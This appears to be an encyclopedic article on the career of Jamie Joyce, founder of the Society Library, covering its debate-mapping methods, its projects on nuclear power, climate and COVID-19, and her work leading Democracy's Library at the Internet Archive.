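# The career of Jamie Joyce, founder of the Society Library

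## Who is Jamie Joyce, and how did she come to found the Society Library?

Jamie Joyce is the founder, president and executive director of the Society Library, a US nonprofit in Orlando, Florida. Its analysts extract arguments about public issues from articles, videos, podcasts and posts, and link them in databases meant for free public use. Their subjects have included climate change, COVID-19 and nuclear energy. Joyce has also run a department at the Internet Archive, the digital library best known for its copies of old web pages. According to her biographies, she had an earlier career in international sustainable development.

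The Society Library arranges what it collects in debate maps, each of which starts from a question, such as what a country should do about nuclear power. The answers people give to the question are called positions. Each position has arguments for and against it, and each argument breaks down into claims, which are single statements that someone can support or dispute. In a podcast interview from around the end of 2022 (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of Currents 076*), Joyce gave the example of the claim that nuclear energy is the safest form of energy production. Any claim can have its own arguments for and against, which contain further claims, so a map may have many levels before it reaches the evidence.

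Joyce compared this with Wikipedia, which she admires and edits. Wikipedia's editors must decide how much of a topic's single page each view deserves, while a debate map has no such limit on space. The Society Library also declines to mark claims true or false. Instead, its analysts use labels to tell the reader when they looked for evidence and found none, or when they lacked the resources to check.

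Several biographies, including the one in The Jim Rutt Show's *Currents 076*, describe the Society Library as a "collective intelligence organization". Collective intelligence means methods for combining what many people know or argue so that a group can reason or decide better. An opinion poll is a simple example that records how many people hold a view, while a debate map records the reasons they give. The term also covers the organization's work beyond its databases. InfoconDB's speaker profile, *Jamie Joyce*, mentions teaching students to analyze media critically, helping fact-checkers supply context, and building decision-making models for local government.

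### Work in sustainable development

There is little documentation of Joyce's development career. The most specific account is a short passage in FWD50's *Jamie Joyce*, a speaker page from the 2020 edition of a Canadian conference on technology in government. According to that page, she oversaw 30 projects in more than 20 countries and represented her non-governmental organisation at the United Nations. Foresight Institute's *Jamie Joyce*, a profile from a US nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, has the same passage word for word, so the two are effectively one source, most likely a text that Joyce supplied.

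A different text was in circulation by July 2024, when You Are Not So Smart's *YANSS 292* (2024) introduced her to podcast listeners as "a career nonprofit executive" who "allocated capital" and worked with communities in places that the UN considered furthest from sustainable development. Startupfest's *Jamie Joyce*, another speaker page, repeats this description. Together with the older passage, it suggests that her job involved choosing and funding local projects, but neither text gives more detail about her duties.

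Neither text names the NGO, her post there or the years. The UN role is hard to assess for the same reason. Thousands of NGOs have consultative status at the UN, which lets them send accredited representatives to meetings, and such a role can be a full-time job or an occasional duty. It is also unclear whether she represented more than one organisation. Deep Tech Week's *Jamie Joyce*, a speaker page from 2026, mentions "NGOs" in the plural, but the earlier biographies use the singular and are probably more reliable. None of these biographies gives her education.

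All the biographies describe development work as Joyce's background, which implies that it came first. But because dates are missing, they don't show whether she had left it when she set up the Society Library or did both for a time.

### The founding

Joyce says she was inspired to found the organisation by a phrase in Benjamin Franklin's autobiography, "in the sincere spirit of inquiry after truth". Franklin used it to describe the debates at his club, the Junto. Posting as JamieTheJoyce in *Show HN*, on the discussion site Hacker News, she added that the club eventually created the first public subscription library in the United States. Her organisation's formal name is still the Benjamin Franklin Society Library, but it operates as the Society Library.

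The history behind this is sound, if slightly compressed. Franklin started the Junto in Philadelphia in 1727, when he was 21, as a weekly meeting for what he called "mutual improvement". New members had to profess, among other things, that they loved truth for its own sake, according to The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Junto*, which counts the library among several institutions that grew out of the club's discussions. The library, the Library Company of Philadelphia, dates from 1731, well before the United States existed. Books were scarce and expensive in the colonies, and members bought low-priced shares to build up a common stock. Smithsonian Magazine's *How Ben Franklin Invented the Library as We Know It* also reports that Franklin founded the library because he had become convinced that the Junto needed an authoritative one to settle basic facts. That makes the precedent closer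 to Joyce's project than her short post suggests, though she set out to collect the debates themselves rather than books to inform them.

No outside witness confirms the moment of inspiration, and the post is undated, although its references to AI tools place it years after the founding. Joyce's attachment to Franklin is older than the post. Finding My Quiet Place (2019), a podcast, called him her idol, and its host photographed her that year at her desk with a bust of him on it. The Society Library also echoes the phrase in its statement of values, where it asks staff for "complete open-mindedness and sincere inquiry after truth".

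One reason Joyce gave Rutt for founding a library, rather than a campaign or a research institute, was practical. The internet already contains most of society's ideas, but a search for a particular claim brings up scattered pages that mention it, without the arguments that bear on it. She wanted society to have a library of its own ideas, with claims linked to the arguments about them.

The rest of her answer was based on principle. Joyce regards freedom of thought as a human right and holds that people are entitled to beliefs that others think are wrong. She also places the Society Library in the tradition of American librarianship, with its opposition to censorship and its doubt that any person or institution is wise enough to decide what others should read. The organisation hires librarians partly for that reason. In its values statement, it says "we exist to change the context in which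 people think".

People on Twitter criticised this principle, objecting that setting a harmful or baseless idea beside a well-supported one gives it undeserved weight. Joyce told Rutt that the organisation responded by changing its wording, from promising equal inquiry into all points of view to promising equal scrutiny. She did not narrow the collection, however. Asked about people who believe the Earth is flat, she said the library would certainly include their arguments, along with the counter-arguments, so that people need not start the same argument from scratch each time. Her defence depends on the library providing context for each claim, so it is weakest where her analysts have not had the time or money to do so.

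The Society Library's founding date is less certain than the reason for its founding. The firmest date is November 2014, when the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) ruled the organisation tax-exempt, according to *BENJAMIN FRANKLIN SOCIETY LIBRARY INC*, a third-party copy of the IRS record. The record lists it as an independent corporation, classed as a library, with Joyce as the contact. It is exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which covers charities and educational bodies, so donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income.

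The same web page gives November 2014 as the date the organisation was "established", and *Benjamin Franklin Society Library*, a profile from the nonprofit data company Cause IQ, gives 2014 as the year it was formed. Both may repeat the date of the ruling. An organisation has to exist before it can apply for exemption, so the Society Library dates from November 2014 at the latest and may be older. The IRS record also includes what looks like an earlier web address, made up of the words "founding a revolution".

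The Society Library has remained small. Its revenue was $172,267 in 2022 and $189,311 in 2023, and it spent $47,895 in 2023. Cause IQ lists it as having no full-time employees.

### Internet Government

Early plans for the Society Library went beyond an archive. In August 2019, the host of Finding My Quiet Place introduced Joyce as founder and chief executive of both the Society Library and the Internet Government, which had its own website.

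The best description of Internet Government is in Handshake's *The Society Library*, an employer profile on a job site for students. The profile is undated, but the reviews beneath it are by people who interned in the summer of 2019. It describes Internet Government as a non-partisan programme, outside government, that would "reinvent (without replacing) the legislative process". Researchers would first gather information and arguments from across the web, then analyse, sort and map them, much as the Society Library does now in its debate mapping. The material would then go through a "bicameral process", one with two chambers, as in the US Congress. The design was supposed to withstand corruption, collusion, misinformation and the tyranny of the majority.

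The profile does not explain who would sit in the two chambers, what each would decide, or how the result would reach legislators. The last gap matters most, because a process that leaves the existing legislature in place can affect the law only if lawmakers choose to consider its results. The profile also mentions no bill or issue that had been through the whole procedure. On this evidence, Internet Government was a plan with a research stage under way rather than a working institution.

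Joyce was still presenting the idea in 2020. Her FWD50 biography lists Internet Government as a project alongside COVIDConvo and the Great American Debate, which was on climate change. Her keynote there, "Debating as a Nation", addressed the same problem. According to the abstract, emails had replaced letters and tweets had replaced town criers, and the question was how technology might improve on polls and surveys as a way to represent the arguments and desires of a whole nation.

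The 2024 biography does not mention the name, but describes modelling "the logic of debates about policy issues". The interest in lawmaking outlasted the name. According to InfoconDB's profile, people have used the Society Library's methods both to break down legislation and to produce it, though the profile gives no example.

### The order of events

The Society Library predates Democracy's Library, the Internet Archive's programme for collecting government publications. The Internet Archive launched the programme in October 2022, almost eight years after the IRS ruled on the Society Library's tax status. The order is therefore wrong on Deep Tech Week's 2026 speaker page, according to which Joyce launched Democracy's Library "before establishing The Society Library".

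The tax record is a recent copy, so it cannot prove by itself that Joyce was in charge in 2014, but the case does not depend on it. In a Handshake review, a student who worked in Orlando as a climate research intern from May to August 2019 named "Jamie" as a supervisor. Finding My Quiet Place called Joyce the Society Library's founder in August 2019, as did FWD50 in 2020. Foresight Institute also called her the founder when it listed her as a 2022 fellow.

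Her work at the Internet Archive appears only after that. FWD50's later page *Jamie Joyce* lists her as director of the US division of Democracy's Library, a post she received after leading a study of how American governments manage their documents. *Democracy's Library Leads a Workshop at International GovTech Conference* (Joyce, 2023), a post on the Internet Archive's blog, lists her as one of the Archive's representatives at that year's FWD50 in Ottawa.

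The mistake may have started with the biography that You Are Not So Smart and Startupfest both used. It lists her work with the most recent first: Democracy's Library, then the Society Library, then sustainable development. Reading the first two items as chronological would give the order on the Deep Tech Week page. The dated sources instead indicate that Joyce had founded the Society Library by November 2014, was leading it by 2019, and took on Democracy's Library no earlier than autumn 2022.

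## What has the Society Library built, and how does its debate mapping work?

When Joyce spoke to Rutt in late 2022, the Society Library had published only its work on nuclear energy, mainly a map of the debate over Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear power plant. Its collections on climate change and COVID-19, which were larger subjects, were unfinished. Analysts had built all of these collections largely by hand, using roughly the same procedure.

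### From a topic to a map

Mapping a debate starts with a survey that the staff call a topic flyover, in which analysts list the broad subjects people argue about. For nuclear energy, these included waste, safety, cost and the years it takes to build a reactor. The analysts then gather material on each subject, identify narrower subtopics in it, and repeat the process for those subtopics.

Next the analysts break the material down into claims. One paragraph of a news article may contain several, and they store each claim with the quotation it came from. Then they sort the claims by topic. They normally settle the wording of the questions only after this sorting because, as Joyce explained on The Jim Rutt Show, a question determines what counts as relevant. For instance, a researcher who begins by asking how a country should cut its emissions has already left out everyone who doubts that emissions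 matter. Sorting the claims first lets the analysts see which questions people are disputing.

The last step is to link positions, arguments, claims and evidence. Joyce counts more than 20 kinds of link in *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work* (2026), including "supports", "refutes", "qualifies" and "presupposes". The distinctions matter because a good counterexample defeats a claim that something always happens, while a qualification only narrows it. One claim can bear on several arguments, so the finished structure is a network, though parts of it look like a tree.

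The entry for a claim can include several wordings, from simple to technical, along with the original quotations, links to Internet Archive copies of the sources, and videos or images that express the same idea. Readers can search the Diablo Canyon collection, browse its map, or use a format called Papers, an interactive document in which clicking on a sentence opens the arguments for and against it.

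According to *Working Group 7*, the Foresight Institute's summary of a workshop discussion with Joyce, the maps did not include the probability that each claim was true, because her team wanted to gather as much relevant information as possible before judging likelihood. By 2026 Joyce was writing that the software could also express the mathematics of a probabilistic argument, and that users could feed a map into their own models.

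### Diablo Canyon

The Diablo Canyon map addresses the single question of what should happen to the plant, whose two reactors were due to close in 2024 and 2025. Joyce's analysts found nine positions in the debate, and she listed six of them for Rutt: close the plant on schedule; close it at once; keep it open; keep it open only if PG&E, the utility that runs it, hands it to someone else; keep it only as a "polygeneration" plant, which makes products such as fresh water or hydrogen as well as electricity; or replace its reactors with another type.

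Suppose a reader opens the position that the plant should stay open. One argument for it concerns safety, and might rest on the claim Joyce used as her example, that nuclear energy is the safest way to produce energy. Opening that claim shows the passages where analysts found it, with links to the sources, and the arguments for and against it. A supporter might cite deaths per unit of electricity. An opponent might reply that a worldwide average is weak evidence about earthquake risk at one site in California, citing documents such as the seismic safety hearings, which the analysts also collected. This branch is an illustration, but its levels are the ones Joyce describes.

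In 2022 Joyce said the map contained about 5,000 arguments. Her 2026 essay lists 5,862 "arguments, claims, and evidence", drawn from more than 5,000 references, including economic assessments, government archives and activists' TikTok videos. The earlier figure was probably a loose count of the same entries. The work took roughly 8,000 hours, or about four years for one full-time researcher. All these figures are Joyce's own. She had Claude, Anthropic's language model, rewrite the essay in the style of the blogger she was answering.

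Her accounts differ on whether the map is complete. She told Rutt that the team had finished and published it. In 2026 she wrote that it was unfinished and still messy, and that mapping stopped when the grant ran out. Posting on Hacker News as JamieTheJoyce, she also warned of unprocessed data. The later account is less flattering to her and probably more accurate. A branch of the map may therefore be sparse because the argument is weak or because the grant ran out before the team could fill it in.

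The question came with the commission, so the analysts could not derive it from the claims as they normally would. Joyce did not tell Rutt who paid for the work, so an outsider cannot judge whether the funder had a stake in how the question was worded. However, the nine positions, which include immediate closure, make a biased question less likely.

### Climate change and COVID-19

The climate collection is a better example of the usual order of work. Joyce's team identified about 278 subtopics in the American debate and found that all of them fitted under six questions: what climate change is, whether it is happening, what causes it, what effects it has, what people could or should do about it, and why the debate has gone on for so long. Joyce describes five of these as factual questions and one as a question about what ought to happen. The division is a little too neat, since the "ought"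 question also covers what people *could* do, which depends largely on engineering and cost rather than values.

She also told Rutt that the collection held hundreds of thousands of claims, each under just one of the six questions. At the pace of the Diablo Canyon project, even 100,000 entries would take more than 130,000 hours. Her team presumably collected and sorted most of the claims without tracing them to evidence, which fits her description of the collection as scaffolding with much work still to do.

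A single, very small grant funded the COVID-19 collection, and work stopped when the money ran out. The collection's answers to the question of what the virus was included a natural virus that had passed from animals to people, an accidental leak from a laboratory and a weapon released on purpose. Joyce cites the project as evidence that obscure ideas are worth including, because her analysts had noted hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin as supposed treatments by March 2020, before either became a political cause. But hydroxychloroquine was not obscure by the end of that month, since President Trump had promoted it at a White House briefing on 19 March. Ivermectin is the better example, though nobody outside the organisation has confirmed the date.

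Neither collection appears to have come out since. Joyce still gives the nuclear map as her example of a hand-made map in her Hacker News post and her 2026 essay, while her newer, larger maps rely on AI.

### Money, staff and clients

Joyce says the Society Library began without funding or institutional backing. Cause IQ lists grants of $50,000 from Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs pledge part of their wealth to good causes, and of $45,000 and $38,000 from Foic Charity. It also lists $10,000 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and $8,000 from the Internet Archive, where Joyce has also worked. These grants total $151,000, but Cause IQ doesn't link any of them to a particular map.

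In 2023 the organisation spent only about a quarter of its income, and its year-end assets rose to $202,667 from $67,978 a year earlier. This seems inconsistent with the accounts of projects halted for lack of money, but grants that arrived late in the year or were meant to last several years could explain it. Joyce was paid little, either $25,240 according to Cause IQ or $10,000 according to Intellispect's *Benjamin Franklin Society Library Inc*, another digest of tax filings. The other two directors, Sharon Hammond and Julia Bossman, were unpaid, according to Intellispect. Deep Tech Week's *The Society Library*, an organisation profile from 2026, also lists Hammond as chief operating officer and treasurer, and Stephen Wicklund as a software developer.

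Joyce hires librarians as analysts for their skills as well as their principles. She thinks they are badly underrated as data scientists, because they are trained to organise and label information. Students also do some of the work as part of their education. In one exercise, they write down what they believe about some part of the climate debate, then look for the best evidence that the opposite is true. Joyce says many have told her, unprompted, that the training gave them a new way of seeing. She contrasts their enthusiasm with the disillusionment she has heard about among professional fact-checkers, but her evidence for the students' enthusiasm is what they chose to tell her as their teacher.

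The number of students is uncertain. Deep Tech Week's profile mentions university students from 32 institutions, while Joyce's 2026 essay describes "thirty-plus university students" learning the methods. Both could be true only if nearly every student came from a different university, so one figure may well be a misreported version of the other.

The organisation offers fact-checkers what InfoconDB calls "context-checking". The closest thing to a public example is its analysis of *Plandemic*, a 26-minute video of COVID-19 conspiracy theories that spread widely in May 2020. The fact-checker PolitiFact checked eight of the most misleading claims made in the video by Judy Mikovits, a former National Cancer Institute scientist. The Society Library's usual method would instead break the whole video into claims and build the best case for and against each, without giving a verdict. You Are Not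 So Smart links to the organisation's analysis but does not describe its findings.

The Society Library uses its maps differently in its work for city governments. Civic Tech Field Guide (2024), a directory of technology projects for public life, dates the organisation's decision tool to 2021 and describes it as "micro-voting". Participants vote on the positions and arguments that make up a proposal, not only on the proposal as a whole. The organisation builds these models for clients and hopes to link them to its debate maps, so that the approach could expand from cities to the whole country.

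The directory entry gives no rule for turning the small votes into a decision, and the rule can change the result. For example, three councillors might agree that a new road is worth building only if it is both affordable and safe. One thinks it is both, one thinks it is affordable but unsafe, and one thinks it is safe but too expensive. Two of the three find the road affordable and two find it safe, but only one thinks the city should build it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and any system of voting on separate reasons has to deal with it.

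There is little evidence of the tool in use. The entry says people have called its effect "mindset shattering", but doesn't name them, and the organisation has claimed the listing as its own. Joyce writes that a mediator brought her team in to help cities make decisions on ballot measures, and that a senator and a think tank asked which policy to pass, but she names none of them. Deep Tech Week's profile also lists news organisations and companies as clients. The Society Library recorded no income from services in 2023, so any clients that year paid nothing or paid through donations.

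### Safeguards against bias

Clients and readers have to trust that analysts are not biasing the maps. Joyce told Rutt that the organisation had 22 methods for countering its own biases, and described several. The most distinctive comes from a CIA manual on analytical technique. An analyst states the exact opposite of a claim and then steelmans it, putting that opposite in its strongest form before judging it. The team also built search engines that draw on sources with known, differing political leanings, and more than one person looks at the same material.

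Inverting a claim requires judgement. The opposite of "nuclear energy is the safest source" could be that some other source is safer, or that nuclear energy is the most dangerous. The first is much easier to defend, so the analyst's choice affects how strong the other side looks. Steelmanning has a similar drawback, because the improved argument is not quite what anybody said. It is sensible to keep the original quotation with each claim so that readers can check how far the analyst has moved from it.

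In 2022, Joyce was still planning the most useful test, which was to measure how often several people agreed when they labeled the same material independently. Researchers call this intercoder reliability. Low agreement would show that the labels depended on who applied them, but high agreement would be less conclusive because analysts who share a bias would also agree.

Joyce puts as much weight on culture as on technique. The organisation's values statement, reproduced by You Are Not So Smart, has five headings: intellectual honesty, intellectual independence, intellectual inclusion, earnest service, and love of information and individuals. Under its practical guidance, staff must not dismiss a claim because it comes from a conspiracy website or a meme, and they should actively look for "fringe, isolated, or distant ideas". Other parts are ideals, such as "detach yourself from opinions",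 and an outsider cannot check whether staff meet them.

She also pointed Rutt to the organisation's platinum transparency rating from GuideStar, a database of US nonprofits. Charity Navigator's *Benjamin Franklin Society Library Inc.* gives no rating because Charity Navigator has not received the data it needs. This is not necessarily a mark against the organisation, which files a shortened tax return with less information. These ratings concern how a charity is run and have little bearing on whether its maps are fair.

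### The dispute over false balance

The objection from Twitter about undeserved weight would apply even if the analyst were impartial, since readers who see two views in the same format may assume experts are divided between them. Steelmanning could make this worse, because analysts may word a fringe idea better and support it with better evidence than its proponents ever did.

Joyce answers that each claim comes with counter-arguments, evidence and labels. She thinks these are more useful than a phrase such as "most scientists believe", because readers can see what the evidence is, how researchers produced it and whether anyone has repeated the work. She also argues that unreliable sources sometimes carry a distorted version of something true. She gave the example of the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones, whose misstatements she said could occasionally point a researcher towards real information.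 The organisation explains its reasoning in a written policy and invites the public to comment on it.

This is a good answer for a reader who follows a claim down to its evidence. It helps much less if the reader stops at the list of positions, as many will, because Joyce says the Diablo Canyon map is too large to fit on a screen. The label "No evidence found" is also ambiguous, since it may mean that none exists or that the analysts did not find the right archive. Showing how strong the evidence is beside each position would help hurried readers most, but the organisation would then have to say which answers are better supported, and that comes close to the verdicts on truth that Joyce refuses to give.

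The Diablo Canyon map is also a mild test of the objection, because its main question is about what people should do, and none of the positions she described is as plainly false as the claim that the Earth is flat. A finished COVID-19 map would have been a much harder test, because it would have listed the claim that the virus was a deliberately released weapon beside the claim that it arose naturally.

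### Wikipedia and the people who use the maps

Wikipedia deals with the same problem in the opposite way. Its rules against "undue weight" allow little or no space for views with little support in reliable sources. Joyce thinks this works well for science and history but badly for polarised subjects, where a few editors with time to spare can settle the wording. She told Rutt that she and another editor kept reversing each other's changes to a page she considered biased, until she received a warning. She had also edited Wikipedia pages to see whether Google's top answer would change with them, and found that she could make it wrong.

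As a remedy, she proposed working with Wikipedia, whose articles could link each disputed statement to a Society Library page with the arguments about it. She had suggested this to some people at Wikipedia by late 2022, without result.

By 2026 Joyce was using Wikipedia to defend argument mapping in general. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and runs a grants programme, had explained why he always turns down projects that promise to fix debate. He said in the version on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) that real debates almost never break down into arguments that anyone can map. He also doubted that such projects had any users, because people who argue online want to persuade others and, he wrote in *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work*, "formal argument mapping is an inefficient way of convincing people".

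Joyce agreed with much of this. She accepted that maps will not persuade someone who does not want to change their mind, and that people often disagree more about how to frame an issue than about the facts. But she said her users were always people who must make up their minds about an argument, such as a councillor with a vote the next day, and not the people having it. A trial record is similarly more useful to an appeal judge than to the lawyers who argued the case. She thinks the complexity of real debates is the reason to map them, since nobody can hold thousands of linked claims in their head.

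That is a fair reply to Alexander, but it describes a narrower project than the public library she presented to Rutt. In the 2026 essay, the map is mostly a record that supports a report, a bill or a chatbot and that others can audit. She expects most people to study the maps themselves only if somebody requires them to.

Wikipedia is a less helpful comparison for Joyce. It shows that the public will use a large, sourced reference work on contested subjects, but it relies on a vast number of volunteers, while the Society Library needed 8,000 hours to map the debate over one power plant and still ran out of money. She plans to close that gap with automation.

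Whether the maps improve anyone's thinking is an open question. Joyce told Rutt that she wanted to find out if reading opposing views in the library leaves people less hostile than arguing with an opponent does, but she had no results. In her 2026 essay, she offers client requests and student praise as evidence of the maps' value, but cites no study of readers. A basic trial would not be difficult. Researchers could give some people the Diablo Canyon map and others a few good news articles, then compare what they understand about the dispute and how they regard those who disagree with them.

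## What has she done at the Internet Archive, the Foresight Institute and other organisations?

In 2023 Joyce became director of the US division of Democracy's Library at the Internet Archive, while remaining executive director of the Society Library. The Internet Archive role, her largest outside her own organisation, dealt with a problem her analysts faced when making the Diablo Canyon map, which was that they had to look for government records agency by agency.

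### The launch of Democracy's Library

Before she had the job, Joyce hosted the launch at the Archive's headquarters in San Francisco on 19 October 2022. Caralee Adams reports in *Community Turns Out to Celebrate Promise of Democracy's Library* (2022) that Joyce told the audience misinformation was rampant while good government data was scattered across federal, state and local agencies.

Sharon Hammond, the Society Library's chief operating officer, also spoke and gave a practical example. About five government bodies monitor Diablo Canyon's ecological impact, and each keeps its reports on its own website. Hammond wanted a searchable repository with working links and a register of the relevant agencies. That would have saved the Society Library's analysts time, though it is not clear how much of their work on Diablo Canyon was searching.

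Brewster Kahle, the Archive's founder, planned Democracy's Library as a ten-year project and opened it with material the Archive already had. This included US government websites collected since 2008, copies of government sites from 200 other countries, digitised microfilm from NASA and other bodies, and searchable text from 50 million government PDFs. Despite its name, the collection was not limited to democracies. Columbia Journalism Review's *Archiving official documents as an act of radical journalism* mentions an Egyptian ministry's report on food aid to Kenya and a video of the United Arab Emirates' ambassador to Kuwait.

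### The study of government information

Joyce's first task was to find out why the public had such trouble using information that was supposed to be public. From November 2022 to February 2023, she led a small team in what the Archive called a landscape analysis, a quick survey of the whole field. This study led to her appointment.

The team interviewed librarians, archivists and other information professionals. They also consulted government officials, technologists who build tools for government and civic groups, and people who use government information, and reviewed legislation and agency reports. The executive summary of the Internet Archive's *Declaring Democracy's Library (U.S.)* does not give the number of interviews or explain how the team chose participants, many of whom may already have wanted reform.

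According to Joyce's later FWD50 biography, the team found more than 70 ways in which public knowledge management is "challenged, broken, or not linked". The executive summary does not list them, and the total depends on how finely the team divided the problems. For example, a file with no date and no links could count as one problem or two.

In *Challenges of Federation* (2023), a talk at DWeb Camp in California, Joyce grouped the problems into three levels: artifacts (individual documents or datasets), the platforms that hold them, and the wider system of government. She had given an example that fits each level a month earlier in *Collect, Preserve, Democratize* (2023), an interview with the Filecoin Foundation for the Decentralized Web (FFDW), one of the project's funders.

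At the document level, she pointed to the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 US election. The government put it online as a PDF with almost no live links. To check a statement, a reader must copy the citation and search for the source separately.

The example of a platform was the federal data catalogue, which lists more than 200,000 datasets on subjects such as immigration and student debt. Joyce's team took a stratified sample of 1,000, drawing from each group within the catalogue so as not to miss any. A quarter of the links were dead, with a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the problem probably affects around 50,000 datasets.

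A dead link may only mean that an agency moved the file without correcting the catalogue. Joyce said the Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores dated copies of web pages, usually had an earlier version. But an old copy is of limited use to someone who needs this year's figures. She also said federal law requires the government to keep the catalogue up to date. The dead links are the study's best evidence, because other researchers could repeat the test.

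Joyce complained that nobody had a full list of the places to look for government records. Even the number of federal agencies was uncertain, with the estimates she cited ranging from 630 to 800. State and city bodies add many more, and some official websites have addresses outside .gov and .mil. Somebody studying the environmental impact of nuclear power plants might need records from 15 or more organisations, and would have no way of knowing whether they had found them all.

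It is also unclear what the collection should include. During the Diablo Canyon debate, Joyce's team saw websites built for public utilities to answer residents' questions, much as officials would at a town hall meeting. She accepted that these were not really government records but thought an archive should capture them because they were part of the debate. This fits the Society Library's approach, but it makes an already huge collection harder to define.

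The executive summary goes well beyond these findings. It predicts a "big data renaissance in political science" and investigative access to policymaking for every local journalist, and it ends with an appeal for funders. It also criticises "data cartels" for guarding public information, a term that is the title of a book by the law librarian Sarah Lamdan. The book came out in the month the study began, and the Archive promoted it with an online talk. The summary was partly a pitch for the programme that then employed Joyce, which is a reason to treat its predictions as hopes, though it has no bearing on the number of dead links.

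The summary's claim that the public is legally entitled to the data is also too strong. Federal government works are generally free of copyright, but states have sometimes claimed copyright in theirs. At the launch, the Archive gave its annual Hero Award to Carl Malamud, whom Georgia had sued for posting its official legal code. Malamud won in the Supreme Court after years of litigation.

### Filecoin's part

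The Filecoin Foundation supported the study, and both it and FFDW supported the programme that followed. Filecoin is a storage network whose users earn cryptocurrency for keeping copies of other people's files. The two foundations' support covered the start of Democracy's Library, which the Internet Archive estimated would cost at least $100 million. The Archive acknowledged that nobody had yet committed "the big money".

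Filecoin also supplied storage. In September 2023, Filecoin Foundation's *Democracy's Library Announces More than a Petabyte of Data Uploaded* (2023) reported that the project had uploaded over a petabyte to the network, enough for 500 billion pages of printed text. The upload included the End of Term crawls, copies of US government websites made as each presidential administration ends. Joyce announced the milestone in October in *Celebrating 1 Petabyte on the Filecoin Network* (2023), on the Internet Archive's blog.

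The network protects the records against loss by keeping several copies of each file, but it is much less help to a researcher who does not know which of 15 agencies to ask. Joyce told FFDW that Filecoin had a critical role in building a central repository that people could search, though searching depends on good cataloguing, wherever the files are. She was also speaking to a funder with an interest in promoting the network. Both foundations were still supporting Democracy's Library in February 2025, according to the Internet Archive's *Update on the 2024/2025 End of Term Web Archive* (2025).

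### Director of the US programme

Joyce presented the study's results at an Archive workshop on 16 March 2023, the project's first public presentation since its launch. Andrea Mills, executive director of Internet Archive Canada, described the Canadian work, which was further along. It included digitising government publications with the University of Toronto. The Archive was still asking librarians and archivists for comments through a survey.

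FFDW gave Joyce's title as US project lead in May 2023, and the page for her DWeb Camp talk in June called her US director. That page also describes her as a former chief operating officer of a UN-accredited NGO, which it does not name. Her older biographies do not mention this post.

In November 2023, Joyce and Mills ran a 90-minute workshop at FWD50 in Ottawa. They showed officials how AI could improve the results of digitisation and the descriptions that make government documents easier to find. They then covered modelling public deliberation, structuring policy and representing constituents' views, topics closer to the Society Library's work than to an archive's. FWD50's *Discovering Government Data and Integrating AI into Research, Policy-making, and Deliberation* shows that the organisers advertised both parts.

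The officials also wrote down what their jobs involved, how they already used AI, what problems they had and which services they wanted. Joyce hoped the answers would help the Archive decide what Democracy's Library should offer. In her account, she quotes one enthusiastic participant but does not mention any service that came out of the exercise.

The Society Library may have spent so little in 2023 partly because Joyce also worked at the Internet Archive, which would have left her less time for new maps.

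The date of her departure is uncertain. She was still a director at the Archive on 30 January 2024, according to The Dynamist's podcast episode *Can AI Unlock Transparent Governance?* (2024). In November 2025 the Internet Archive welcomed Merrilee Proffitt as director of Democracy's Library in the US, in an announcement that does not mention Joyce. By January 2026 Deep Tech Week described Joyce's work there as past. She therefore left during the 22 months between the podcast and Proffitt's appointment, and the position may have been vacant for part of that time. None of these sources gives a reason for her departure.

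### The programme since then

Proffitt came from OCLC, a library cooperative, where she had managed a partnership of research libraries. By mid-2026 Democracy's Library held more than 11 million items, according to the Internet Archive's *Government Information Belongs to Everyone*. FFDW had counted half a million documents in May 2023, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. The additions include more than 125,000 records and briefs from US Supreme Court cases.

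The Archive also joined the Federal Depository Library Program in 2025, a network of over 1,100 libraries that receive government publications and make them available to the public. Kahle told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that joining did not change how the Archive operates.

The need to protect government information from deletion has become more urgent since January 2025, when the federal government began removing a large amount of material on health, education and science from its websites. The End of Term crawls preserved some of it. Joyce's study had concentrated on information that was public but hard to find, but deletion was already a concern at the 2022 launch, where an environmental researcher described how the first Trump administration had taken down pages about the Clean Power Plan.

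The lack of an index is still a problem. In March 2026 the Archive brought 120 librarians, journalists, researchers and others to San Francisco for a forum on government information. One conclusion, according to the Archive's summary, was that the field was "fragmented and under-described" and that somebody needed to map who was doing what, which is much the same point Joyce had made three years earlier.

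A new federal grant may help with part of this by funding ATLAS, a two-year programme that will train 100 government and partner institutions in digital preservation and build a shared portal for finding state and local records. Joyce's plan covered every level of government, so ATLAS would complete only part of it even if it succeeded.

### The Foresight Institute

Joyce was also a fellow of the Foresight Institute in 2022, the year Democracy's Library began. Her full title, according to The Jim Rutt Show, was Collective Intelligence Fellow. Foresight started in 1986 to promote nanotechnology and has since taken up other fields, including AI and neurotechnology.

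Foresight's fellowships generally last a year and offer mentoring, contacts and places at workshops rather than a salaried research post, so Joyce could hold one while running the Society Library. Foresight lists two recordings of her from its Intelligent Cooperation Workshop, one about mapping debates automatically and one about building links with the security field.

Other people in collective intelligence do quite different work. Foresight's podcast has featured Divya Siddarth, in *Collective Intelligence for Collective Progress*, whose Collective Intelligence Project works on the democratic governance of powerful technologies rather than mapping arguments. The fellowship shows that Foresight thought Joyce's approach promising, but it did not test whether the maps work.

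### Wikitongues and other honours

Joyce has served on the board of Wikitongues, a nonprofit that is building an archive of the world's roughly 7,000 languages and supports efforts to revive endangered ones. Her FWD50 biography listed her as a board member in 2020, as did The Dynamist in January 2024 and Deep Tech Week in January 2026. These biographies and introductions, written for events, do not show when she joined or whether she served without a break.

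A volunteer board governs Wikitongues, according to the organisation's *Governing Board*. Her seat is therefore an oversight role, and her biographies do not credit her with any particular project there. Like the Society Library, Wikitongues tries to preserve things that larger collections tend to leave out.

Deep Tech Week also calls Joyce "an award-winning artist", without naming the award or who gave it, and mentions talks at TEDx and at RightsCon, a conference on human rights and technology. The Foresight fellowship is the only honour confirmed by the organisation that awarded it.

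## What is her present work with AI, and what has she said about it?

Joyce still leads the Society Library. Deep Tech Week's speaker page, indexed on 2 June 2026, lists her as founder, president and executive director, and includes "AI-driven debate modeling" among the organisation's tools. Such modeling means getting software to do what her analysts did by hand for the Diablo Canyon map.

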